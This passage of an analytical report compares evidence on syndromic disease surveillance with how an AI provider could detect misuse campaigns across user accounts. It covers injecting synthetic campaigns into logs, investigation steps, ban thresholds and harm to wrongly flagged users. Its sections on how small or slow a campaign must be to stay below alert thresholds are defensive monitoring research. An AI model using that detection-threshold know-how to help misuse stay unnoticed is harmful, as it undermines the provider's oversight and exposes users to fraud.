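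Following up live alerts is the only way to learn whether staff can do anything useful with them. It can also uncover outbreaks nobody knew about. But investigations are expensive, experts disagree about what counts as an outbreak, and researchers learn of a missed outbreak only if someone else reports it.

Researchers can also test one part of a system on its own. Begier, Sockwell and colleagues (2003), in *The National Capitol Region's Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance System*, assigned 3,919 emergency visits to syndromes twice, once from the patient's complaint and once from the discharge diagnosis. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.64 overall, but only 0.10 for sepsis and 0.08 for neurological illness. Patients rarely arrive saying they have sepsis, so a count of sepsis complaints would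 miss most cases however good the algorithm was.

### The CDC's 2004 framework

Buehler and colleagues wrote their framework when health departments were paying for new systems that nobody had shown to be useful. The framework's main criteria are timeliness, validity, usefulness and cost.

To assess timeliness, the framework divides the time between exposure and intervention into steps, such as data processing, statistical analysis and investigation. A faster algorithm shortens only the statistical analysis.

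Validity means the balance between sensitivity and predictive value. Measuring sensitivity requires a separate, reliable record of the outbreaks the system missed, so the framework recommends that departments document how every known outbreak was discovered. It also recommends adding simulated outbreaks to historical data and repeating the simulation many times under different conditions.

Evaluators judge usefulness by asking what staff did because of an alert, and whether staff would have learned of the outbreak anyway, perhaps from a doctor's phone call. False alarms take up staff time, and too many of them can lead staff to ignore a real outbreak.

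### The 2017 New York comparison

Mathes and colleagues at New York City's health department tested whether newer methods would beat the ones they already used. They used data from 51 emergency departments that handled about 98% of the city's emergency visits. They tuned each method on data from 2007 to 2009, then evaluated it on data from 2010 and 2011 with simulated outbreaks added.

The citywide tests used 300 copies of the two-year data, each with one outbreak added. The outbreaks had three sizes, labelled as one, two and three standard deviations of the daily count, and three shapes: a single-day spike, a common exposure that produced cases over 3, 5 or 15 days, and person-to-person spread over 15 to 32 days. Most added very few cases a day. The diarrhoea outbreaks averaged six extra cases a day, while the city normally had 144, with a standard deviation of 42.

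The researchers set every method to a specificity of 95%, which means a false alert on 5% of ordinary days. With five syndromes, that is about 91 false alerts a year. The best citywide method was Holt-Winters, a forecast that keeps updating its estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern. This table shows the share of outbreaks it detected. The last column shows the calculated chance of at least one false alert during an outbreak, if false alerts fell on random days.

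| Shape | Small | Medium | Large | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single day | 30% | 65% | 95% | 5% |
| Common exposure, 3–15 days | 27% | 33% | 67% | About 30% |
| Person to person, 15–32 days | 45% | 55% | 65% | About 69% |

The chance column matters because the study counted an outbreak as detected if the method raised an alert on any of its days, which gives a method about 30 opportunities to detect a month-long outbreak by accident. In practice, false alerts tend to come in runs, which would make the chance figures somewhat lower. Even so, Holt-Winters clearly beat chance only on single-day spikes and large common exposures, and there is little sign that it detected slow outbreaks. Across all methods, alerts came on at most 8% of outbreak days, hardly more than the 5% expected on ordinary days.

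Mathes and colleagues also give overall detection rates: 19% for Holt-Winters, 16% for a time-series model called ARIMA, 15% for a regression, 13% for a modified C2, 11% for a temporal scan statistic and under 2% for a CUSUM. These rates are hard to reconcile with the breakdown, in which Holt-Winters never falls below 27%, and Mathes and colleagues don't explain the difference. Holt-Winters ranks first or close to it in both sets of figures, and the CUSUM ranks last.

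Positive predictive value was below 7% for every method, but the study design made a low value almost inevitable. Each two-year series had one added outbreak and about 36 false alerts. Even if a method detected every one-day spike, only one in about 37 alerts would be correct, or 2.7%.

No method was consistently the fastest. When the Holt-Winters method detected a large outbreak, its first alert came on average about a quarter of the way through outbreaks caused by a common exposure. For outbreaks that spread from person to person, it came about two-fifths of the way through, or around day nine of a 23-day outbreak.

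Detection was worse in the local tests. The researchers added 120 outbreaks of respiratory illness. On average, an outbreak lasted nine days and added two cases a day to each of three postcodes. The postcodes normally had four visits a day for respiratory illness, with a standard deviation of five. At 95% specificity, a spatial scan statistic detected 3% of the outbreaks and a Bayesian regression detected 2%. A mixed regression model and the space-time permutation scan detected none.

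The permutation scan had done much better in Kulldorff and colleagues' earlier replay of New York data, where its strongest signal involved 28 more cases than expected over two days. The 2017 outbreaks were far smaller. The 2017 settings may also have made detection harder, because a signal must be stronger to stand out from chance in a wider search. The 2017 scan searched areas with up to half the city's visits and periods of up to 30 days, while the earlier replay was limited to 5 kilometres and seven days.

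The department kept its spatial scan statistic, which did slightly better than the alternatives and was easy to run. It also began running the permutation scan. Analysts could program either scan in three days, while the Bayesian regression took ten weeks.

### Twenty-one algorithms on simulated data

The largest comparison used only simulated data. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) tested 21 algorithms on 231,000 series of weekly counts with various trends, seasons and outbreak sizes. These are some of the algorithms' average results.

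| Algorithm | Ordinary weeks with an alert | Outbreaks detected | Detected in first week | Alerts in outbreak weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43% | 34% | 58% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 57% | 46% | 45% |
| C1 | 6.9% | 66% | 57% | 21% |
| C3 | 7.4% | 54% | 9% | 25% |
| Bayes 2 | 9.4% | 81% | 69% | 25% |
| CUSUM with regression | 44.2% | 84% | 74% | 10% |

The CUSUM detected the most outbreaks, but it also raised an alert in 44% of weeks without an outbreak. An algorithm that alerts that often would flag the first week of 44% of outbreaks by chance. Bédubourg and Le Strat mostly used a software package's default settings, so better tuning might have improved the CUSUM's results. They concluded that no method was good enough for reliable monitoring in a large surveillance system.

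The last column reflects a simulation in which 6.2% of weeks belonged to an outbreak. If only one week in 1,000 did, about 2% of the improved Farrington method's alerts would be real, instead of 58%.

A rising trend in the data made false alerts 2.75 times as common, after adjustment for the data's other features. This matters for a provider whose traffic is growing quickly.

### How large must an outbreak be?

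In *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, Colón-González, Lake and colleagues (2018) worked out the smallest outbreaks that England's four national systems could detect. These systems cover a telephone helpline, family doctors, out-of-hours doctors and emergency departments. The researchers simulated an influenza pandemic and the spread of *Cryptosporidium*, the parasite behind the Milwaukee outbreak, through contaminated water supplies. They considered an outbreak detected when the count stayed above its limit for three days in a row, which almost eliminated false alerts.

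Before adding an outbreak to the baseline, they estimated how much of it each system would record. Suppose contaminated water makes 1,000 people ill in the large city they studied. About 2.3% would contact an out-of-hours doctor, the system covers 65% of those services, and 75% of the patients would be recorded as having diarrhoea. That leaves

$$1{,}000 \times 0.023 \times 0.65 \times 0.75 \approx 11$$

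extra records. In emergency departments, where only 0.01% of the ill would go and coverage was 15%, it would take almost 90,000 ill people to produce one extra record.

All four systems detected every simulated pandemic. Family doctors' data gave the earliest alerts, after 47 to 102 days depending on how fast the virus spread. By then, 9,400 to 14,200 people in England had symptoms, which is a small fraction of the population but far more than the first few patients.

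Water outbreaks were much harder to detect. The best system had an even chance of detecting one only if 700 to 1,300 people had symptoms, and the alert then came after 18 or 19 days. Colón-González and colleagues doubt that such a late alert would be much use. The largest simulated water outbreaks, however, were detected within three or four days.

Detection depended heavily on coverage. In one rural area, out-of-hours data covered only 7% of services and detected 5% of the smallest water outbreaks. Full coverage would have detected 93% of them.

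The choice of data can matter as much as the amount. *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks*, a 2021 review, cites a San Francisco study in which drug sales had a sensitivity of 4–14% for gastrointestinal disease. In another study in the review, health insurance and similar administrative records detected 73% of simulated waterborne outbreaks, and more than 90% of the signals were correct.

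### What happened to live alerts

New York City's surveillance for stomach illness is a harder test than simulation. In *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, Balter, Weiss and colleagues reviewed 236 alerts from November 2001 to August 2004, of which 98 were citywide and 138 were local.

Three-quarters of the citywide alerts came during the yearly epidemics of norovirus and rotavirus. Another citywide rise, after the blackout of August 2003, probably reflected a real increase in diarrhoea. Investigators linked none of the local alerts to an outbreak.

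Over the same period, the surveillance system detected none of the 49 gastrointestinal outbreaks that the department learned of from other sources. In 36 of these outbreaks, few or no patients had gone to an emergency department, so a better algorithm would have had little to detect.

Some of the 138 local alerts may have reflected real outbreaks. Staff kept written records of only 20 of the 236 investigations, and emergency doctors rarely order the tests that would show whether patients have the same infection. In February 2004, the department sent 20 specimen kits to clinics during a citywide rise. Ten children returned specimens, and four tested positive for norovirus, but those results arrived six weeks after the investigation began.

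Other live systems also produced many alerts for each useful one, although their figures measure different things.

| System | Statistical alerts | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Rural China, 15 months | 40 | 5 confirmed outbreaks (12.5%) |
| Austrian reception centres for asylum seekers | 405 | 26 higher-level warnings (6.4%) |
| England's national systems | Not given | Public health action after about 0.8% |

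The Chinese figures come from *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system*. Reports from a single primary school picked up four of the study's five confirmed outbreaks, and these were the only alerts in that province. In the other province, 36 alerts turned up one confirmed outbreak. The Austrian figures come from *A Syndrome-Based Surveillance System for Infectious Diseases Among Asylum Seekers*, and the English figure comes from Colón-González and colleagues.

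An algorithm can perform very differently on two diseases because outbreaks of one are more common. *Automatic Outbreak Detection Algorithm versus Electronic Reporting System* compared an algorithm's alerts for norovirus and *Campylobacter* with officially reported outbreaks. The algorithm detected a somewhat larger share of the norovirus outbreaks (59% of 4,309) than of the *Campylobacter* outbreaks (44% of 118), but its norovirus alerts were much more likely to match a reported outbreak (about three-quarters did, compared with 6% for *Campylobacter*).

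### What the reviews conclude

Meckawy, Stuckler and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks*. Of 68 studies, 42 found that an early warning system worked on its own, and another 16 found it useful alongside other surveillance.

The 62% figure is not a success rate, because the review relied on each study's own conclusion about whether its system was effective, and the studies had no common standard. The review included only diseases that might cause a pandemic and left out outbreaks confined to one facility and food poisoning in schools, which are among the kinds New York missed. Most of the studies were retrospective, so they show that a count rose early but not that anyone would have acted on it.

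The newest reviews are more cautious. *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries* (March 2026) found that every included study reported early warning signals, but most didn't report whether officials used them at the time. The exception was a school absence system that led to 85 calls from public health staff and reportedly prevented 67 clusters of illness. Prevented clusters are hard to count because nobody can observe what would have happened without the calls.

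*Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, found high specificity, moderate sensitivity and low positive predictive value. It recommends using these systems to complement traditional surveillance. Balter and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about New York two decades earlier.

### The dispute over usefulness

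Critics argue that syndromic surveillance rarely finds an outbreak before doctors do. Balter and colleagues are especially persuasive because they ran the system they criticise. They describe it as a backup to ordinary reporting, although it was designed to give early warning. They argue that a system sensitive enough to find small outbreaks raises so many false alerts that staff can't pick out the real ones.

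Defenders of syndromic surveillance value it for uses other than detecting outbreaks. *Syndromic surveillance: two decades experience of sustainable systems* describes how England's systems have been used to track seasonal influenza, measure how many people a heatwave affected and who they were, and reassure officials during the 2012 London Olympics. *Evaluation of the Connecticut Hospital Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance System* notes that earlier studies found emergency department data useful for following norovirus through a season, but not for detecting gastrointestinal outbreaks early.

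The two sides disagree more about what the systems are for than about the evidence. Tracking a known epidemic is easier than discovering an unknown one, because staff already know which count to follow and don't need to decide whether a rise is real. A provider could have the same advantage when measuring how large a known spam network has become, or whether it shrank after a round of bans.

Buehler and colleagues say that a lack of alerts is credible reassurance only if testing has shown that the system can detect outbreaks of the kind and size that officials want to rule out. Based on the English estimates, a month without alerts is good evidence against a fast-growing influenza pandemic that began months ago, but little evidence against a contaminated water supply that has made 300 people ill.

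Muscatello, Churches and colleagues (2005), in *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system*, describe a system that Sydney set up for the 2003 Rugby World Cup. Like other sources, it found no major threat from the tournament. But it missed two outbreaks that were already under way, because it had too little earlier data to identify the counts as high.

### Which outbreaks the methods detect

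Outbreaks are easiest to detect when they are large compared with normal variation and arrive all at once. Suppose a usage cluster averages 400 conversations a day, with a standard deviation of 40. If model traffic behaved like New York's emergency visits, the best method would usually detect 120 extra conversations on one day. If the same 120 were spread over two weeks, they would add about nine a day, and the method would do little better than chance.

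Syndromic surveillance can detect very large outbreaks even when they grow slowly, but only after many people are ill. It mostly misses small local outbreaks and outbreaks whose victims never appear in the data. This suggests that a burst of distillation requests would be fairly easy to find, while a new method of fraud might have hundreds of users before the number of cases was high enough to notice.

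### A test for model traffic

A provider could measure how well these methods detect misuse by adding synthetic misuse campaigns to its real logs. The campaigns should follow the patterns in published cases. The provider would tune each method on several months of traffic, then test it with the same settings on later months, as Mathes and colleagues did.

| Synthetic campaign | Published pattern | What to vary |
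|---|---|---|
| Burst of similar requests from many accounts | Illicit distillation | Total requests; requests per account |
| Fixed template in small batches | Bengali fake news | Number of batches; days between them |
| New practice among unconnected users | Software for directing groups of hacking agents | Speed of growth |
| One task split into different pieces | Korean-language malware accounts | Number of pieces; how alike they are |

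The provider should add whole conversations, with account details and times, before summarising or clustering. Raising a cluster's daily count directly would be easier, but it would assume that every added conversation had been clustered correctly. As with the English outbreaks, much of a campaign can be lost before anyone counts it. If a campaign has 1,000 conversations, the provider samples 10% of traffic, and 60% of the sampled conversations land in the same cluster, that cluster's count rises by only 60.

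Each test should run twice, once on the unaltered logs and once with the campaign added. A campaign would count as detected only if adding it caused a new alert and the flagged cluster contained some of its conversations. This would exclude the chance detections that probably inflated New York's results for long outbreaks.

Alerts in the unaltered logs may be false, or they may be real campaigns that nobody knew about. Staff could investigate a random sample of them, mixed with alerts from synthetic campaigns, without being told which are which. If 5 of 50 sampled alerts turned out to be real misuse, the provider could estimate that about 10% of its live alerts were real. It would also learn from the synthetic alerts whether investigators can recognise a campaign.

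To compare methods fairly, the provider should allow each the same number of alerts per week, based on how many its staff can investigate. It should run its existing single-conversation and cross-account monitors on the same logs as the new method. The most useful result is the number of campaigns that the new method finds first or that only it finds. Timeliness should include the time spent investigating, and the provider should report how much of the campaign was already over when staff could have acted.

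The test needs many campaigns of each size and shape. New York added 20 single-day spikes of each size, so its 95% detection rate means that 19 of 20 spikes were detected. If a method detects half of the campaigns, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way with 20 campaigns and about 10 with 100.

The main risk is that synthetic campaigns would be too easy to find. If one model writes all of them, they may share a style that real campaigns don't, which would make them easier to cluster. So several teams should write them, ideally people who haven't seen the detection method. The provider should also replay campaigns it has already banned, as van den Wijngaard and colleagues did with Legionnaires' disease, and check that the method finds those too.

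## What do missed outbreaks and false alarms teach?

Average detection rates show how often surveillance fails, but individual cases show more clearly why. Google Flu Trends and the air-sampling programme BioWatch produced wrong results, while few local officials could use the output of BioSense, another American system. In the first weeks of COVID-19 and in the anthrax attacks of 2001, doctors and laboratories noticed outbreaks that no statistical system had detected.

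### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's searches. The CDC's measure, the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, came out one to two weeks late. Google's software compared the 50 million most common American searches with several years of CDC figures and picked the 45 that matched best. Those searches would show the current level of flu as long as ill people kept searching in the same way.

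Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that Google's estimates explained 91% of the weekly variation in national flu figures for the years used to build the model, but only 64% afterwards. In New York the share fell from 89% to 3%.

Those later years included the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic, in spring 2009. At its peak, flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits in New York City, while Google's estimate for the state was 1.4%. Staff at Google and the CDC examined the searches to find out why. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that 48% of the search volume in the model concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the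 amount of illness would have predicted. People may also search differently in spring than in winter. Many people searched for "swine flu", but the model didn't include those searches because they hadn't tracked flu in earlier seasons.

Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 with about 160 searches, most of them about symptoms. In the winter of 2012–13 the new version estimated the national peak at 10.6% of doctor visits, when the true figure was 6.1%. The estimates had been too high in almost every week since August 2011. News coverage of a bad flu season may have added to the error that winter by prompting healthy people to search. Google had also changed its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Either change could increase flu searches even if no more people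 were ill. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance.

Model traffic could drift in the same way, and probably faster. If a chatbot started offering to turn its answers into text messages, the number of parcel-fee messages might double without any new fraud. A provider knows when it made each change and can reread the conversations behind a rise, whereas Google couldn't find out whether a person searching for "fever" was ill. But Google could compare its estimates with CDC figures every week, while nobody publishes the true number of misuse campaigns, so a provider's indicator could be wrong for years before anyone noticed. As a safeguard, staff could label a new random sample of conversations each month and check whether the classifier's labels still match theirs.

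Choosing 45 searches from 50 million also meant that some probably matched by luck. A provider would run the same risk if it tested thousands of traffic features against a few dozen known campaigns and kept the ones that fit best.

### BioWatch

BioWatch samples the air in American cities for microbes that an attacker might release. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in 2003, within 80 days of President Bush announcing it. By 2015 it had about 600 collectors in more than 30 areas. Each collector draws air through a filter, which staff take to a laboratory to test for the genetic signatures of five agents. If a test is positive, the laboratory runs further tests for the same agent, and it declares an alarm if those are positive too. The alarm comes 12 to 36 hours after the collector captures the agent.

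In *Biosurveillance* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, counted 149 BioWatch alarms from 2003 to 2014. None came from an attack or a threat to public health. Most came from harmless relatives of *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia. The laboratories were detecting real bacteria that live naturally in the environment, but scientists had had no reason to look for them before BioWatch, and nobody had measured how common they normally were.

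BioWatch averaged about one alarm a month nationwide. That is far fewer than the five clusters a day New York's staff reviewed when testing MUSES, but a BioWatch alarm might mean that somebody had attacked a city. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that the repeated false alarms set off tense deliberations among officials. GAO's chief scientist later told the newspaper that health authorities needed assurance about what an alarm meant, according to WGCU (2015), a public broadcaster. How many false alarms people will tolerate depends on what each one requires them to do.

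DHS adopted a stricter test criterion in 2011, and in December 2012 it added tests that distinguish *Francisella tularensis* from its harmless relatives. There were no further alarms through 2014. However, GAO notes that the yearly number of alarms had already varied widely for unknown reasons, so the changes may not explain all of the drop. A stricter criterion also makes the system more likely to miss a real attack. DHS couldn't say how much more likely, because it had never specified how well the system needed to perform. Officials believed that BioWatch could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they couldn't test this by releasing live agents in a city. The programme has continued, and DHS offered $10 million for about 20 awards in *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026).

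AI providers also face false alarms from harmless activity, since a security student's requests can look much like a hacker's. But they can measure how often this happens before anyone has to respond to an alert. A provider could run a new detector on several months of stored traffic without sending alerts, while staff read what it flags. It could also add synthetic misuse campaigns to real logs to see whether the detector finds them, a kind of full test that BioWatch can't run. It would have to repeat both checks regularly, because harmless uses of a model change much faster than bacteria evolve.

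### BioSense

The CDC spent about $184 million on BioSense, its national syndromic surveillance system, from 2003 to June 2008, according to GAO's *Health Information Technology* (2008). CDC officials said that in 2007 the data helped identify ten local health events. CDC staff spotted one of the ten before the local health department did.

BioSense received data from about 570 civilian hospitals and nearly 1,200 military and veterans' facilities, but its coverage of a particular area could be poor. One local department said the system included only 7 of the 27 hospitals in its area. Of the eight users whom GAO interviewed in depth, five complained that they couldn't see data on individual patients. They could learn from an alert that respiratory illness was rising, but not whom to test. Military officials preferred their own system because BioSense grouped its figures by state, and they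 were responsible for particular bases.

The CDC had designed the system with little input from state and local departments, even though they do most of the investigating. Many of them already had tools that suited them better. Of the state, territorial and large-city departments that replied to a 2007–08 survey, 83% had a syndromic surveillance system, according to *Summary of data reported to CDC's national automated biosurveillance system, 2008*.

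Seven of the eight users in GAO's sample still found BioSense useful for following events they already knew about, and six said it had helped them respond to emergencies. The sample was too small to show what the other 500 or so users thought. Nobody could calculate whether the system was worth its cost, because the officials GAO interviewed didn't track the benefits.

A provider is much better placed to follow up an alert than the CDC was, because it can open the conversations behind the alert, provided it has kept them, and act on the accounts itself. But it may lack local knowledge. An analyst who doesn't follow politics in Bangladesh might not recognise a party slogan in a Bengali headline. Business customers also know things about their users that a provider doesn't. If 200 fake invoices come from one bank's account, the bank can say whether it ordered them for fraud training. So the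 alert and the relevant conversations should go to someone who knows the language or the customer.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

Doctors in Wuhan raised the alarm about COVID-19 in late December 2019, after seeing several patients with unexplained pneumonia. China had set up a reporting system for such cases after the SARS epidemic of 2003, but hospitals had rarely used it.

Narrow case definitions then hid much of the spread. Early criteria in Wuhan required a link to the Huanan seafood market, so patients who had caught the virus elsewhere were hard to count. Officials later widened the definition several times. On 12 February 2020, Hubei province began counting patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a positive laboratory test, and reported nearly 15,000 new cases in one day. Most of that jump came from the new definition, but an aberration detection system would have wrongly flagged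 it as a surge in infections.

The United States made a similar mistake. At first, the CDC mainly limited testing to people with symptoms who had been in China or in contact with a known case. A fault in its test kits also delayed testing by state laboratories. In late February, a patient in California with no known exposure waited several days for a test because she didn't meet the criteria. Her positive result was the first clear sign that the virus was spreading unnoticed in the country.

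Routine data contained signals too, such as the cluster that the Dutch system ERNIE later found in doctors' notes. A health department would have needed a test for the virus and a reason to test those patients to act on the cluster at the time.

A provider can make the same mistake if it bases a definition on the first campaign it finds. A detector built to find the Bangladeshi operator's batches of 15 headlines would miss the next operator if that operator asked for 20. The campaigns it did find would all use batches of 15, which would reinforce the provider's belief that all such campaigns do, much as the Wuhan criteria kept selecting cases linked to the market.

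A definition of misuse that proves too narrow is easier to correct than a case definition in an epidemic. A provider can apply a wider definition to all its stored conversations within hours, whereas health officials can rarely test people for an infection they had two months ago. But staff who see a signal still have to report it, and they may hesitate if the suspicious accounts belong to a large customer. Somebody outside the sales team should therefore decide whether to investigate.

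### The anthrax letters of 2001

On 2 October 2001, a 63-year-old photo editor in Florida went into hospital with a fever and confusion. *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) reports that the state laboratory confirmed anthrax from his spinal fluid two days later. Someone had posted anthrax spores to his workplace. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* reports that 22 people across the country developed anthrax that autumn, 11 of them from inhaling spores, and that five died.

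In *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics*, Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues (2003) examined the 11 inhalational cases from the 2001 anthrax attacks, which were too few and scattered for syndromic surveillance to detect. Hospitals admitted seven of the patients at their first visit, which left no time for an earlier warning. Doctors sent the other four home with diagnoses of viral syndrome, bronchitis or gastroenteritis, so a syndromic system would probably have split them between categories.

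Meanwhile, ordinary laboratory cultures of blood or spinal fluid pointed to anthrax within about a day for eight of the 11 patients. Hospitals routinely take blood cultures from people admitted with a fever and severe respiratory illness, so the test is done even if the doctor doesn't suspect anthrax.

Buehler and colleagues argue that syndromic surveillance has a better chance with other diseases, particularly those with a long mild stage that routine tests can't identify. It also helps if many people fall ill at about the same time. In a 2004 letter to a CDC journal, three people who worked on such systems worried that the article would leave readers thinking the systems were ineffective and unproven. *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* (Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues, 2006) reports that syndromic surveillance could detect a substantial share of simulated anthrax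 outbreaks before doctors did, but only with false positives.

For an AI provider, the closest equivalent of a routine blood culture is a single-conversation monitor that checks every request. It will usually be the first to detect a campaign that includes an obviously harmful request, such as the blocked grant application for work on a mosquito-borne virus. Comparing many conversations is more likely to detect a campaign of mild requests spread over weeks. The provider runs both methods, so it can combine them quickly. As soon as a monitor blocks one request, staff can search for accounts that sent similar ones.

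### Signs that surveillance is failing

The causes of these failures would show up in a provider's own records, often before a campaign did serious damage.

| Cause | Where it occurred | What a provider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy drift | Google Flu Trends | The classifier increasingly disagrees with staff who label random conversations |
| Unmeasured background | BioWatch | The same harmless activity causes most alerts |
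| Data without local knowledge | BioSense | Investigators close many alerts without reaching a conclusion |
| Narrow case definition | COVID-19 | Every confirmed campaign closely resembles the first |
| No planned response | COVID-19 | Alerts wait for days because nobody has the job of investigating them |

A faster detector doesn't help if there is no plan for responding to its alerts. DHS once hoped to replace BioWatch's filters with machines that would give a result in under six hours. GAO warned that the number of lives saved would depend on how quickly cities responded, which was largely outside the department's control. An AI provider controls both detection and response, so it can decide in advance who will investigate an alert and what they may do.

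### What should happen after an alert

The Florida investigation is a good model, even though it started from one patient, a photo editor, rather than a statistical alert. Traeger and colleagues first defined a confirmed case as a compatible illness plus laboratory evidence. Investigators then reviewed more than 500 intensive care records for missed cases and inspected the places the patient had visited in the previous 60 days. They found no spores in 44 samples from outside his workplace, but his keyboard and mailbox at work tested positive, and from these results they knew whom to protect.

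Suppose a provider gets an alert about a rise in parcel-fee messages from 300 accounts. Investigators should first check that the rise is real. A logging error could have counted each conversation twice, or a new summarising model could have moved old messages into the cluster. These checks need to be quick. *Visualization techniques and graphical user interfaces in syndromic surveillance systems* points out that the time gained by automatic detection is easily lost while people separate real outbreaks from false alarms.

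They should then write down what counts as a case. One reasonable definition is an account whose user asks for parcel-fee messages and also shows some evidence of fraud, such as imitating a courier they have no connection with. Epidemiologists often separate suspected, probable and confirmed cases, which lets them search widely without treating everyone they find as a confirmed case. A provider could do the same and ban accounts only in confirmed cases.

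The next step is to review a random sample of accounts rather than conversations, because a few busy accounts could dominate a sample of conversations. If 30 of 50 accounts meet the definition, about 60% of the cluster is fraudulent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That would mean roughly 180 fraudulent accounts and 120 honest ones.

The campaign may extend beyond the cluster, so investigators also need to estimate its full size. One method, which epidemiologists borrowed from counting wild animals, compares two separate searches. If the first finds $n_1$ accounts, the second finds $n_2$ and $m$ accounts turn up in both, the estimated total is

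$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a search for similar text finds 200 fraudulent accounts, a search for shared payment cards finds 120, and 80 are in both. The estimated total is 200 × 120 ÷ 80, or 300 accounts. The two searches found 240 different accounts, so about 60 are still missing. The estimate will be too low if operators who reuse cards also tend to reuse text, since the searches will then overlap more than they would by chance.

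Investigators can start to limit the damage before they have finished counting. In Florida, they offered antibiotics to 1,114 people who had been in the building, although they found spores in only two of the 1,076 people whose noses they swabbed. Antibiotics have side effects, but the risk was small compared with that of untreated anthrax. A provider could likewise slow down all 300 accounts or ask their owners to verify their identities, and ban only the accounts that investigators had confirmed. However, acting early may warn the operator before staff have found the remaining accounts.

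A simple rule helps to match the action to the evidence. Let $p$ be the probability that an account is fraudulent, $b$ the harm that the action would prevent if it is, and $c$ the harm the action would do to an honest user. Acting is better than doing nothing when

$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

If banning an honest user does as much harm as banning a fraudulent one prevents, a ban is justified only when the probability of fraud is above 50%. For an identity check that stops fraud equally well but does a hundredth of the harm to honest users, the threshold is only about 1%. By this rule, banning the entire cluster would be better than doing nothing, since 60% of its accounts are fraudulent. But it would also remove 120 honest users, whom investigators could spare by checking each account.

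Finally, investigators should record what they found and did, including when the alert was false. Otherwise the provider can't calculate the positive predictive value of its alerts or learn which ones to ignore. Such records can be unreliable. *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response* reports that local health agencies in Ontario logged some public health action for 946 of 1,969 respiratory alerts (48%). But 19% of the entries on whether an alert mattered for public health were missing, and many of the rest were contradictory. Where staff had marked a response as unwarranted, 38% of the logs still described one. The researchers decided not to use the entries on whether alerts mattered.

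### How Anthropic's practice compares

Anthropic's policy of taking no automated action on clusters alone would protect the 120 honest users in the example above, as long as staff reviewed the accounts individually. The published description of Clio doesn't explain how staff define a case, how many accounts they read before acting on a cluster, or how often they find nothing wrong. Because Clio's cluster names tend to overstate harm, an investigator who has just read the name "uncredentialed legal advice" may see misconduct in an ordinary question about a lease. Reading some conversations before seeing the cluster's name would reduce this risk.

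A cross-account monitor that refuses requests as they arrive needs a different safeguard, because a person can't review every refusal in time. The provider could let the monitor refuse single requests automatically but require a human decision before any ban, so a wrongly refused user would lose one answer instead of an account.

### Harm to wrongly flagged users

A ban can do a lot of damage to an honest user. A freelancer may lose a tool they need for work, along with months of saved conversations. If a software company loses its account, its customers lose the service too. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. If even one in a thousand of those bans was a mistake, 11,400 accounts wrongly lost access.

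Surveillance of groups can also harm people because of what others do. Someone who shares a network address or a popular template with a fraudster may be put in the fraudster's cluster despite doing nothing unusual.

The errors may also fall unevenly, because a rise of the same size stands out more in a rarely used language than in English. If a teacher sets the same homework in both languages, the students who use the rarer one are much more likely to be investigated. The provider may have fewer staff who can read their language. The provider should therefore compare false alarm rates across languages and regions, which requires investigators to record their false alarms.

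Wrongly banned users can regain access by appealing, but only if they know what to contest. A message saying only that the account broke the rules doesn't help someone whose own conversations were harmless. The provider could tell the user that it linked the account to others, without revealing how, and ask for evidence that would settle the matter, such as proof that the user runs a courier firm. A different member of staff should then review the case, and the provider should record each successful appeal as a false positive.

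## What misuse would aggregate surveillance still miss?

Some misuse doesn't show up in aggregate data, however well a provider sets its thresholds. It may be too rare to form a cluster, or it may happen on a service the provider can't monitor. The people responsible may also change their methods once they learn how they are detected.

### Misuse too rare to count

Misuse noticeably raises a count only if it happens many times, and the number needed depends on the baseline. Suppose one usage cluster averages 20 conversations a day and another averages 2,000. Both daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the provider raises an alert when a day's count is more than three standard deviations above the average. The table shows how many extra conversations a one-day campaign must add before the provider is likely to notice it.

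| | Average of 20 a day | Average of 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4.5 | 44.7 |
| Lowest count that raises an alert | 34 | 2,135 |
| Extra conversations for an even chance of an alert | 14 | 135 |
| Extra conversations for a 90% chance | 22 | 195 |
| Even chance, if ordinary users open ten conversations at once | 43 | 425 |

The standard deviation grows with the square root of the average, so a campaign in the busier cluster can be about ten times as large before anyone notices. As a share of normal traffic, though, the rise needed for detection is smaller in the busier cluster, at 7% compared with 70% in the small one.

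Real campaigns would have to be even larger, because sampling and clustering lose some of their conversations. If only 6% are counted, as in the earlier example of a synthetic campaign, it would take about 230 real conversations to produce the 14, and about 2,250 to produce the 135.

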